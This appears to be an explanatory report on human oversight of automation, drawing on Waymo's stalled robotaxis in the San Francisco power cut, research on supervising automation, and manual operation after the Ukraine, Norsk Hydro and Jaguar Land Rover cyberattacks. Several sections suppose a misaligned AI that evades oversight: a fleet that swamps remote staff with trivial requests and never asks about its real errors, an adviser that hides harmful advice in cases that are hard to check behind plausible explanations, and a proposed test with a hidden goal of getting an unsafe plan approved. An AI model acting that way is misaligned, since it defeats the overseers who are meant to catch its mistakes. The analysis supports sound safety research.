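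The agents do not steer or brake, and they do not watch the cars between requests. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had never used it outside training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a stuck car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Waymo said in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars.

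The software can reject bad advice, but it doesn't always do so. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after an agent gave the car incorrect information.

### The evening of 20 December

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it first asks an agent to confirm that the car can go, and the car waits at the junction for the answer. The agent is a human in the loop for that one decision. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it first deployed the cars. It said the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on 20 December, but that a spike in requests created a backlog.

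The times in the table come from the electricity company PG&E (2025), Waymo's (2026) statements to the state regulator, city records in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and text messages quoted in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:09 | The main outage begins |
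| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | The outage peaks at about 130,000 customers, and Waymo recalls some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests from the cars rise far above normal |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:46 | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
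| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives more reports of stalled cars than at any other time that day |
| 20:24 | The chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

Waymo said its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. But emergency dispatchers had begun calling its hotline by about 15:00, about three hours before it suspended the service. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have stopped as soon as its cars began having problems. He called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The city's records support his view, although the first blocked fire engine might have looked like an isolated case at the time.

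Suspending the service did not clear the streets, because cars with no passengers still had to park or return to a depot, and some had to cross dark junctions to get there. The dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that afternoon and evening, and one member of staff spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo said at a city hearing in March that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its answers on the hotline. The overload that had stopped cars therefore also delayed the people who most needed them moved.

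Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 23:00, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, but staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases. SFCTA seems to have confused stops with cars when it referred to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

The number of stops overstates the trouble caused by dark traffic signals, because it includes stops for ordinary traffic and other reasons. The city identified 42 separate incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but this is probably an undercount because its staff were too busy to record every case. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, so the total delay is not publicly known.

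### Why the staff could not keep up

On an ordinary day, the cars' requests for help have unrelated causes. One car might meet a badly parked lorry while another comes to some roadworks. Few cars need help at the same moment, so a small team can serve a large fleet. In a power cut, hundreds of cars need help at once for the same reason.

Waymo has not said how many agents were covering San Francisco that evening. As an illustration, suppose 800 cars share 40 agents, who can each answer one request every 30 seconds.

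| | Ordinary hour | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per car | 1 | 8 |
| Requests from 800 cars | 800 | 6,400 |
| Requests 40 agents can answer | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Growth of the queue | None | 1,600 an hour |

The queue starts to grow as soon as the power fails, even though the agents are busy only about a sixth of the time in an ordinary hour. Based on that ordinary hour, a manager might reasonably think there were too many agents.

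It would not grow at that rate for long if a waiting car makes no new requests. At eight requests an hour from each moving car, the agents can keep up with

4,800 / 8 = 600 moving cars.

The queue therefore levels off with the other 200 cars standing still, each for about two and a half minutes. If confusing street scenes make each answer take a minute instead of 30 seconds, the agents can answer only 2,400 requests an hour. Only 300 cars then keep moving, and the other 500 stand for an average of 12.5 minutes, five times as long as before.

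In the first version of the power cut, 54 agents would have been enough to prevent a lasting queue. But an emergency that produced 20 requests an hour from each car would require 134, and on most days nearly all of them would have nothing to do. It would be cheaper to reduce the number of cars when the staff get too busy, much as a grid operator disconnects some customers to keep the rest supplied. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer cars available if necessary. It can also call in more staff or move work to another centre.

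### One power cut and several failures

The power cut affected the battery-powered cars indirectly, by knocking out traffic signals, and the stopped cars then added to the congestion that the dark signals were already causing. The city's 911 operators received about 40 percent more calls than on an average day, mostly about other matters, and the fire department's calls rose by 58 percent over 24 hours. The cars therefore blocked streets on a day when ambulances and fire engines needed clear roads more than usual. Immobilised Waymo cars also blocked public transport vehicles in seven of the recorded incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes.

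Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile phone networks failed too. Waymo blames the delays on the backlog rather than lost connections, and says a car that loses contact with its agents can still find a place to pull over. An earthquake could damage roads and communications together, which would test that claim. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that regulators should require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants companies to have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

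Stopping is a sensible default for a single car because a passenger is usually safer in a stationary taxi than in one that guesses when to enter a junction. But a stationary car can block an ambulance, and many of them can block traffic across a district. The relays in Spain had a similar weakness because each protected its own equipment while adding to the strain on the grid.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noted that some of the stalled cars were blocking others, so someone might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately, because an agent may correctly advise a car to wait without knowing that the car is blocking ten others.

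### What changed afterwards

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, which could prompt managers to act before a long queue forms. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which shortens the queue because cars there need fewer human confirmations. This may well be the right choice, given how many dark signals the cars crossed without trouble, but people now have less chance to catch a flaw in how the software handles such junctions.

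California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules in April 2026. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Local emergency officials can also order a company to direct its cars out of an area within two minutes (*New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*). The 30-second rule covers the hotline but not the queue of requests from the cars, and a car stuck in a jam cannot leave an area even if the order arrives quickly.

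NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported that a state senator, Dave Cortese, had introduced a bill that would set ratios of remote operators to cars. A fixed ratio would help only if legislators based it on emergency conditions. The illustrative fleet had one agent for every 20 cars, which was more than enough on an ordinary day but too few in the power cut. San Francisco asked the state for a broader measure, emergency plans that grow with fleet size and that companies test in exercises with local agencies. During another emergency in June 2025, the city's dispatchers had already spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without an effective response.

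### Later stoppages in Wuhan and San Francisco

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) adds that the suspected failure triggered safety stops, and that Apollo Go had over 1,000 cars in the city. Wuhan had no citywide emergency to overload the service, so this looks more like the CrowdStrike outage, in which a fault at one supplier stopped many machines.

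The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reported that Baidu's cars did not pull over and that some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads. One passenger was stuck for nearly two hours with lorries passing on both sides. His calls to the number on the car's screen kept disconnecting, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. Police reported no injuries, but videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the cars from behind, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Stopping on a fast road can endanger the passenger as well as inconvenience everyone else.

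California's new emergency rules for robotaxis took effect on 1 July 2026. A few days later, Waymo cars idling in San Francisco's Fourth of July traffic ran out of charge and blocked streets for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). The mayor then asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city again on 18 November, after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Dark signals, the problem in December, are therefore only one of several kinds of event that can stop many cars at once, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

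### If the driving software had the wrong aims

Nothing suggests that Waymo's software was misaligned in December, since the cars stopped and waited as their designers intended. But a misaligned driving system would affect thousands of cars, because one company's software drives them all. After the power cut, for example, Waymo sent its software changes to the whole fleet.

The remote staff would offer little protection against a system that confidently pursued the wrong goal, even if they were attentive and had no queue. They see a situation only when the software sends a request, which it does when it is uncertain, so nothing would prompt such a system to send one. The system could also keep the staff busy with trivial requests while a serious one waited. If staffing levels assume that requests are rare, nobody is free to check the cars that have not sent one.

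Switching off such a fleet would also be awkward. Waymo cleared the streets in December mainly by sending its cars commands to park or return to the depot, which the driving software carried out. If the company no longer trusted that software, it could stop the cars where they were and send people to move them. If 20 crews could each move two cars an hour, they would need almost 21 hours to clear 829 cars, and longer in heavy traffic.

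The harm would still be limited, because each car can block only a small stretch of road, and firefighters moved some of the stalled cars themselves. San Francisco also depended little on robotaxis, so Waymo could suspend the service without leaving the city short of transport. That would change if robotaxis replaced many of its buses and taxis. Even now, the harm depends heavily on timing. A misaligned fleet could exploit an emergency it did not cause, because a stalled car does far more harm when it blocks a fire engine than it does on a quiet evening.

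## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Unlike Waymo's remote staff, who had far too much to do during the power cut, most people who supervise automation have too little to do, because a good system can run for weeks without intervention. Psychologists have tested how well people watch such a system and how well they take over when it fails. People seem to do both worse as the automation improves, though researchers disagree about how far this holds for trained staff in real control rooms.

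### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known statement of the problem. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable still leave them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, which tend to be rare and difficult. Automation also takes away the easy parts of the job, which used to give operators the practice they needed for the hard parts.

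An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice when the automation hands over control. It usually hands over when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills.

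An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. People who controlled a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no such picture and may not have time to build one. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, give a simple way to work out how much time there is:

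last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs.

Suppose an alarm sounds at 14:00, an overloaded line will disconnect automatically at 14:30, and the remedy takes ten minutes. The operator has to decide by 14:20. Someone who has been running the grid all afternoon can probably meet that deadline, but an operator who needs 25 minutes to work out what is happening will miss it.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail, which nobody in FirstEnergy's control room did in 2003. Making operators write down readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

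When the computer is better than the operator at the task, the operator cannot check each decision as fast as the computer makes it and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. This problem is worse with an AI scheduler that weighs thousands of combinations than it was with the automatic controllers of 1983.

Her paper draws on other people's studies and industry experience, so it is more an argument than a test. Later experiments have tested parts of that argument.

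### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted automation as higher if it did more within a step or took over a later one. For each experiment they calculated how consistently a result rose or fell with the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to +1.

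| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better performance during normal operation and worse performance after a breakdown. The team called this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further. The correlations measure the consistency of this pattern, not the size of the drop in performance. Five experiments suggested a loss of awareness, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

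The trade-off was steepest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that compared systems before and after that change, the correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure seems to come from only two of the six experiments, both run by members of the same team. If the finding is right, the imaginary grid scheduler changes in an important way when it goes from forecasting demand to drawing up the schedule. An engineer still approves each plan but no longer practises making one.

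Most of the participants were students. Only three of the 18 experiments tested experts at the task, and the results of those three differed. The experiment with pilots found the trade-off, while the one with air traffic controllers found no effect of automation on either kind of performance.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested for the trade-off with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not tested it properly. In an exchange with another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning took up Perrow's view that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and doubted that simple experiments could predict performance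 in a control room.

Their doubt is reasonable, but it does not remove the problem. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, also used experts and a complex simulation, with three realistic levels of automation, and reported that their results supported some of the laboratory findings. Licensed operators are scarce, so experiments with them tend to be small and can easily miss a moderate effect. The student experiments show that the trade-off can happen, but its size for a trained crew is still unknown.

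### Not noticing that the advice is wrong

Supervisors may accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) notes that there is still little research on it in workplaces that use modern AI. Much of the older work uses short, repeated decisions, which make the effect easy to measure.

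*Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) used a simulated air traffic task in which participants had to spot aircraft that would pass too close to each other. Participants with an automated aid were more accurate than unaided participants when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* reports an experiment in which 24 participants each made 2,400 such decisions, either alone or with an aid that was right 90 percent of the time. The study's model of how people decided suggests that a form of mental restraint lets them benefit from advice without simply obeying it.

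The overall result can hide the damage. Suppose that people are right 85 percent of the time without an aid. With one, they are right 92 percent of the time when its advice is good and 70 percent when it is bad. If the advice is good nine times out of ten, their overall accuracy is

0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 70 = 89.8 percent.

A manager would see an improvement of almost five points, but when the machine made mistakes that the operators were supposed to catch, the operators would do worse than they would have without it.

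Inaccurate automated advice can mislead experienced professionals too. In 2001 Sarter and Schroeder tested how pilots handled ice building up on an aircraft. The pilots did better with accurate advice from an automated aid than with no aid, but worse when the advice was inaccurate.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that people who experienced rare automation failures while training on a simulated process plant checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though some still followed false advice. More checking also adds work. Bainbridge described an earlier experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

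### Not understanding what the system is doing

A supervisor who notices something odd still has to work out what it means. Designers often try to help by making the automation more transparent, for instance by showing what it is doing and why.

In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) ran a series of experiments on whether transparency helps people who supervise automation. It helped when the automation controlled individual components, but the benefits did not reappear in the third experiment, where the automation carried out whole procedures. They advised caution about extending the principle to automation that acts as an agent. This is a problem for AI because people most need to follow a system's reasons when it is an agent carrying out long sequences of actions.

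*Learning for Air Traffic Management* describes MAHALO, a European project that tested AI advice and explanations of it with 35 working air traffic controllers in two countries. The system first learned from how each controller kept aircraft apart. It then offered solutions that matched the controller's own style, the group's average style, or a calculated optimum. The researchers also varied the explanation, using a basic drawing, a fuller diagram, or a diagram with text.

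Controllers responded more favourably to advice that matched their own preferred distance between aircraft. The type of explanation had no overall effect, but its effect varied with the style of the advice. In another experiment, expert and student controllers received AI advice with or without a heat map, a coloured picture intended to explain the advice. The heat map reduced both groups' mental workload and made them more willing to adopt the system.

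People's willingness to use a system is a poor measure of how well they understand it. An explanation should make people more willing to follow good advice and less willing to follow bad advice, so an experiment has to include bad advice to test this.

### No longer knowing how to take over

A supervisor can notice and understand a fault and still lack the skill to deal with it. The most discussed recent evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors carried out without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent.

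The study was observational, so it does not establish that AI caused the fall of six percentage points in a few months, which would be alarming if it had. The researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Critics have disputed the interpretation because the patients or the doctors' workload could also have changed between the two periods. Finding a growth on a video image is also a different skill from running a power grid by hand. The study is a reason to test for lost skill elsewhere, but it is weak evidence of how fast a grid engineer would lose it.

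Bainbridge first suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If that was impossible, she thought they should practise on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach how the process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She warned against training people to follow instructions and then relying on them to think for themselves when the instructions don't cover a situation.

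These suggestions are sensible but untested. A proper test would follow operators for months or years, give some of them regular manual practice, and compare how well each group took over from the automation. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control (2026)*, a study of how controllers judge their colleagues and tools, also recommends protecting controllers' expertise as AI is introduced, but does not test a way to do it. Companies that have had to operate manually after a cyberattack offer some evidence of what staff can still do.

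Practice may also be expensive where operators need it most. Bainbridge pointed out that operators who deal with frequent alarms learn from their normal work, while those with an almost perfect system need the most training. A company could find it hard to justify paying for that training after ten years without a failure.

### Not daring to override

Skill also affects whether people are willing to step in. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She linked this to the confidence operators have when they know they can take over. People who doubt that they can run the plant have good reason to leave the computer in charge, even when they suspect it is wrong.

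Experts do not always defer to machines, though. An earlier project found that controllers were more likely to accept solutions that resembled their own, but sometimes rejected solutions they had produced themselves because they mistakenly believed that a machine had suggested them. Westin, Borst and Hilburn followed up this exception in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. Such a bias against automation would make a supervisor reject good advice as well as bad.

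Experiments probably overstate how readily people would override a system at work, because they rarely reproduce the pressure of having to answer for the decision. Rejecting a suggestion in a simulator has no real consequences, but an operator who cuts off power to part of a city on a suspicion may have to defend that decision for years, as FirstEnergy's staff would have had to do if they had cut power in 2003.

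A more practical approach is to offer people several options rather than ask for a yes or no. TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands, uses an AI tool called GridOptions in its control room. The tool predicts which lines will be overloaded up to 24 hours ahead and suggests several ways to relieve them. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, explain that it shows evidence for and against each option, which should discourage people from blindly accepting or rejecting its suggestions. The operator chooses an option and people carry out the switching, so the tool has no direct access to equipment.

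The researchers tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, all senior operators. In individual control-room sessions, each operator worked through 11 small tasks, such as finding which lines would overload and which switches to change. Four operators completed every task without help. Two asked a question about the last tasks, and the other two needed more assistance, but nobody failed.

| Measure | Operators | Average score out of 100 |
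|---|---|---|
| Success at the tasks | 8 | 90 |
| Trust in AI tools | 8 | 69.2 |
| Ease of use | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload | 3 | 0 |

The scores for ease of use and workload are weak evidence about the average user, because the researchers had picked two of the three operators for their excellent results on the tasks. A larger limitation, which Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, is that the tool never gave poor advice during the test. The results therefore show that operators could use the tool, but not that offering several options helped anyone reject a bad one. Several options might offer little protection anyway if they all came from an AI with the wrong objective.

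This work belongs to AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. Its partners include grid operators, railways and an air traffic service, so it is well placed to run the missing experiments. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report for the year to September 2025, describes 12 test scenarios, 62 performance measures, and software that simulates failures and cyberattacks. It also explains how to measure operators' trust and workload, but gives no results from tests with operators.

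Railways need such tests too, because a decision about one train can delay others across the network. Europe's Rail's *D32.4* (2026) examines a form of automatic train operation that keeps a driver in the cab. It combines a simulation involving several roles with expert advice and a passenger survey, and considers traffic controllers and network controllers as well as drivers. This is closer to real work than an experiment with one person at one screen, because in a control room a colleague may catch a mistake or may assume that somebody else has already checked.

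### If the system wanted its advice accepted

The automation in these experiments fails by accident. In the meta-analysis, for example, the tests of manual takeover began with a complete breakdown, so people knew that they had to act. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A misaligned system could keep giving advice that looked normal, and its supervisors might never know to use their manual skills.

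Accidental errors also occur in both easy and hard cases. A misaligned system that could predict how people would react might give harmful advice only in cases that are hard to check, or at the end of a busy shift. In the invented example above, overall accuracy rose even though the advice was bad in one case out of ten. If mistakes in those cases did the most damage, overall accuracy would still look good until the damage appeared.

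Such a system could also give plausible reasons. The grid scheduler might truthfully report that the old plants it picked for the reserve have enough capacity and cost less than the alternatives. A supervisor would learn more from that explanation than from a list of plants, but would not learn that they rarely start in cold weather. MAHALO's results suggest that supervisors might also respond better to a harmful recommendation if it matched how they like to work. Its system learned individual controllers' preferences, and the controllers responded better to advice that fitted them.

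Hagl et al. exposed staff at the air traffic control centre in Malmö, Sweden, to simulated cyberattacks. The participants had 18 years of experience on average, but none had received training specific to cyberattacks on air traffic systems. Long experience with accidental equipment failures may not teach staff to suspect that an attacker is feeding them false information.

Researchers could test this more directly by giving an AI adviser the hidden task of getting an unsafe plan approved. Some operators would see only the adviser's display and explanation, while others would also have independent readings, or an hour to phone the power plants. Comparing the groups would show how much of the protection comes from having a person in the loop and how much from that person's ability to check the plan independently.

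## Running by hand after cyberattacks: Ukraine, Norsk Hydro and Jaguar Land Rover

Few experiments involve running a real plant for weeks without its computers, but three cyberattacks have forced companies to try. In December 2015, Ukrainian electricity crews restored power by hand within hours. In March 2019, the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro kept most of its production going with pen, paper and manual controls. Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, stopped production for about five weeks from 1 September 2025. People carried out all three attacks, but an operator who no longer trusted an AI controller would similarly have to keep a service going without the software that normally runs it.

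### Ukraine, 23 December 2015

The attackers targeted three regional Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. The fullest technical account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing information on threats, and SANS, a security training institute. The attackers had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months, having got in through infected email attachments. They stole passwords and learned how to use each company's control software.

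At about 15:30 the attackers took over the operators' workstations and began opening circuit breakers, the large switches that connect power lines to a substation. Staff watched the cursors move across their screens and could not log back in (Sobczak and Behr, 2016, *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*). About 225,000 customers lost power.

The attackers also tried to keep the power off. They erased the control computers and cut the backup power supply to a control centre. They flooded a call centre with thousands of calls, so customers could not report outages. They corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the breakers would not have responded to commands even from a repaired control room.

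But crews could still operate the equipment by hand. They drove to the substations, switched it from automatic to manual, and closed the breakers one by one. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* reports that all service was back within three to six hours. One of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, had reconnected its 80,000 affected customers by 18:56.

Getting back to normal took much longer. Lee and Conway, who helped write the joint report, recall in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* that the companies went without their automation for almost a year.

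### Why the crews succeeded

Lee and Conway give most of the credit to operators who still knew how to run the grid manually because they had dealt with ordinary trouble, such as lightning strikes and broken equipment. The substations also still had manual controls from Soviet times, according to E&E News. The companies had added remote control without removing the manual controls. E-ISAC and SANS thought that this automation had made the companies attractive targets, because it let someone open breakers at many substations from a distance.

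The job also suited manual work. A local distribution grid keeps delivering power when nobody adjusts it, so the crews had to close each breaker only once. According to the SANS analysis, many utilities have temporarily lost their control systems without an outage. Balancing supply and demand across a region, however, takes constant adjustment, so a company that switched off an AI scheduler could not replace it by sending out crews.

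Local conditions also made the outage easier to cope with. Sobczak and Behr report that the weather was unusually mild for December, people in the area were used to power cuts, and hospitals had backup generators. E-ISAC and SANS rated the outage's effect on Ukraine's power system as a whole as low.

SANS warned that utilities that rely more on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. This is an expert judgement rather than a test result, but staffing needs alone make it plausible. Marty Edwards, who then ran the US government's response team for attacks on industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is easier for a company with staff in one small region than for one spread over several states.

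Suppose an attack opens the breakers at 60 substations, and a crew needs an hour to reach each substation and close its breakers. A company with 20 crews would finish in three hours, while one that has cut back to five crews would need 12. Keeping one person at each substation around the clock would also take about 250 people, because a week has 168 hours and each person works about 40 of them.

In December 2016, Ukraine suffered a second attack, this time with software built to operate substation equipment. According to Lee and Conway, this software could do in 45 seconds what had taken about 20 people 45 minutes the year before, and the attackers could have used it at every transmission substation with the same equipment. An AI with access to the controls could presumably act as fast. For crews who arrive an hour later, the number of substations attacked would matter far more than a few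 minutes' difference in the speed of the attack.

American experts disagreed about how to respond. Michael Assante of SANS and two colleagues proposed putting more people and non-programmable controls at the most important points of the grid. One of them remembered a man who used to sleep at his substation and change settings when told to. Protecting only the most important points would cost far less than staffing every substation that way. Cris Thomas, a strategist at a network security company, called the return to manual control a step backward and preferred better patches and more secure code. His approach makes sense against intruders, but it would not help against a misaligned controller that the utility had installed itself.

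### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

The attack on Norsk Hydro began with an infected attachment in an email from a trusted customer. Three months later, in the early hours of 19 March 2019, the attackers encrypted files on thousands of computers and demanded a ransom. Hydro refused to pay. *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019), written for Microsoft, describes the response. Microsoft helped with the recovery, so it had some interest in a flattering account.

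Hydro's IT staff shut down the network and servers before anyone fully knew what was happening. Managers wrote warning signs by hand, photographed them and sent the pictures to plants around the world, where staff had them copied at local print shops. Hydro could risk shutting down so early partly because its factory machines did not depend directly on the shared IT platform.

That separation kept most plants running at first. Hydro says four of its five business areas produced at close to normal levels, though with much more manual work. Its hydropower stations escaped the attack because Norwegian emergency rules required their systems to be separate from the company's IT.

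The fifth business area, Extruded Solutions, had far more trouble. It makes aluminium parts for carmakers, builders and other customers, and several of its plants stopped. Insurance Journal (2019) reported on 21 March that the division was running at half capacity. By 28 March three of its four units had reached 80 to 85 percent, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28*. The fourth, Building Systems, had risen to 40 to 50 percent from almost a standstill two days earlier. In early April, Claims Journal (2019) reported that the whole division was close to normal but still relied on workarounds, and that billing and reporting were delayed.

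### Orders, recipes and retired workers

Even with working machines and metal, a factory's staff may not know what to make. BusinessLIVE's *Norsk Hydro cyberattack highlights the crucial role of technology* (2019) quotes Hydro's finance chief as saying that the critical task was to find customers' orders and the recipes for fulfilling them. Staff searched wastepaper baskets for anything someone might have printed.

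Hydro's communications chief, Halvor Molland, recalls in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons* that one plant, at Lichtervelde in Belgium, carried on more or less as usual. Its sales manager distrusted the IT system, so every Monday he printed all the orders and put them in a ring binder.

At other plants, Molland says, Hydro had automated some equipment so thoroughly that nobody in the workforce had ever run it manually. Retired employees came back to help, and newspapers credited them with saving the company. Molland thinks that is an exaggeration, but he also says some factories had removed "a few too many buttons" and would benefit from having some manual controls back.

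Most of Norsk Hydro worked without its usual computers for six to eight weeks. The company estimates the total cost at around 800 million Norwegian kroner, and insurance covered part of it. Extruded Solutions suffered the largest losses.

The case is relevant to AI that has no access to industrial equipment. The attackers stopped some plants by locking up the order book, without having to control a furnace or a press. If an AI kept the orders and planned production, a factory that switched it off might also have to stop, unless someone had kept a usable copy of the plan.

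### Jaguar Land Rover and just-in-time supply

Jaguar Land Rover's stoppage did much more damage outside the company. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that assesses the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the attack cost the British economy about £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, including suppliers and dealers. This modelled estimate includes other firms' losses, so it is not directly comparable with Hydro's figure for its own costs.

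Just-in-time supply explains much of the spread. A factory using it receives parts shortly before it needs them and keeps very little in stock, which reduces storage costs and the money tied up in parts. A seat supplier, for example, might learn only hours ahead which seats to send and in what order. The car factory soon has to stop if the supplier fails to deliver, and a supplier whose customer has stopped receives no new orders and has nowhere to send its seats.

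Suppose a supplier makes seats for a single car plant and can store two days' output. When the plant stops, the supplier has to stop two days later, but it still pays £40,000 a day in wages, rent and loan payments. With £600,000 in cash, it can last 15 working days. A five-week stoppage lasts 25, so the supplier needs another £400,000 from a bank, its customer or the government. If it closes instead, the car plant cannot restart properly even after its own computers are working.

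Perrow classed assembly lines as loosely coupled, which fits a line with a week of parts between stages. Just-in-time supply removes that stock, making the same kind of factory more tightly coupled without any change to its machines. It also couples companies that share no computers. In the example, the attack stopped the seat supplier's work without malicious software having to reach the supplier.

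An AI that managed a carmaker's orders could therefore affect thousands of firms without access to any of their equipment. The harm would spread over days and weeks, much more slowly than a blackout. That would leave time for loans and emergency orders, though someone would still need to know which parts to order.

Printed orders would probably have helped a car plant less than they helped Lichtervelde. Each car needs thousands of parts, and consecutive cars on the line may need different seats, engines and wiring. Staff might know from the printouts which cars customers had ordered, but they would still have to get the right parts to the line in the right order. With a week's stock of common parts, a plant could perhaps build a few simple versions by hand, though at a fraction of its normal speed.

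### What manual fallback needs

The three attacks point to five requirements. The last column of the table is a judgement about AI's likely effects, since none of these companies was working by hand in place of an AI system.

| Requirement | Evidence from the attacks | Likely effect of relying on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that work locally | Ukrainian crews could close breakers at the substation, while some Hydro plants had removed manual controls | None if the AI sits on top of older controls, but serious if new equipment has no manual controls |
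| People who know how to use them | Ukrainian operators were in practice, while Hydro needed help from retired staff | Skills fade and experienced people leave |
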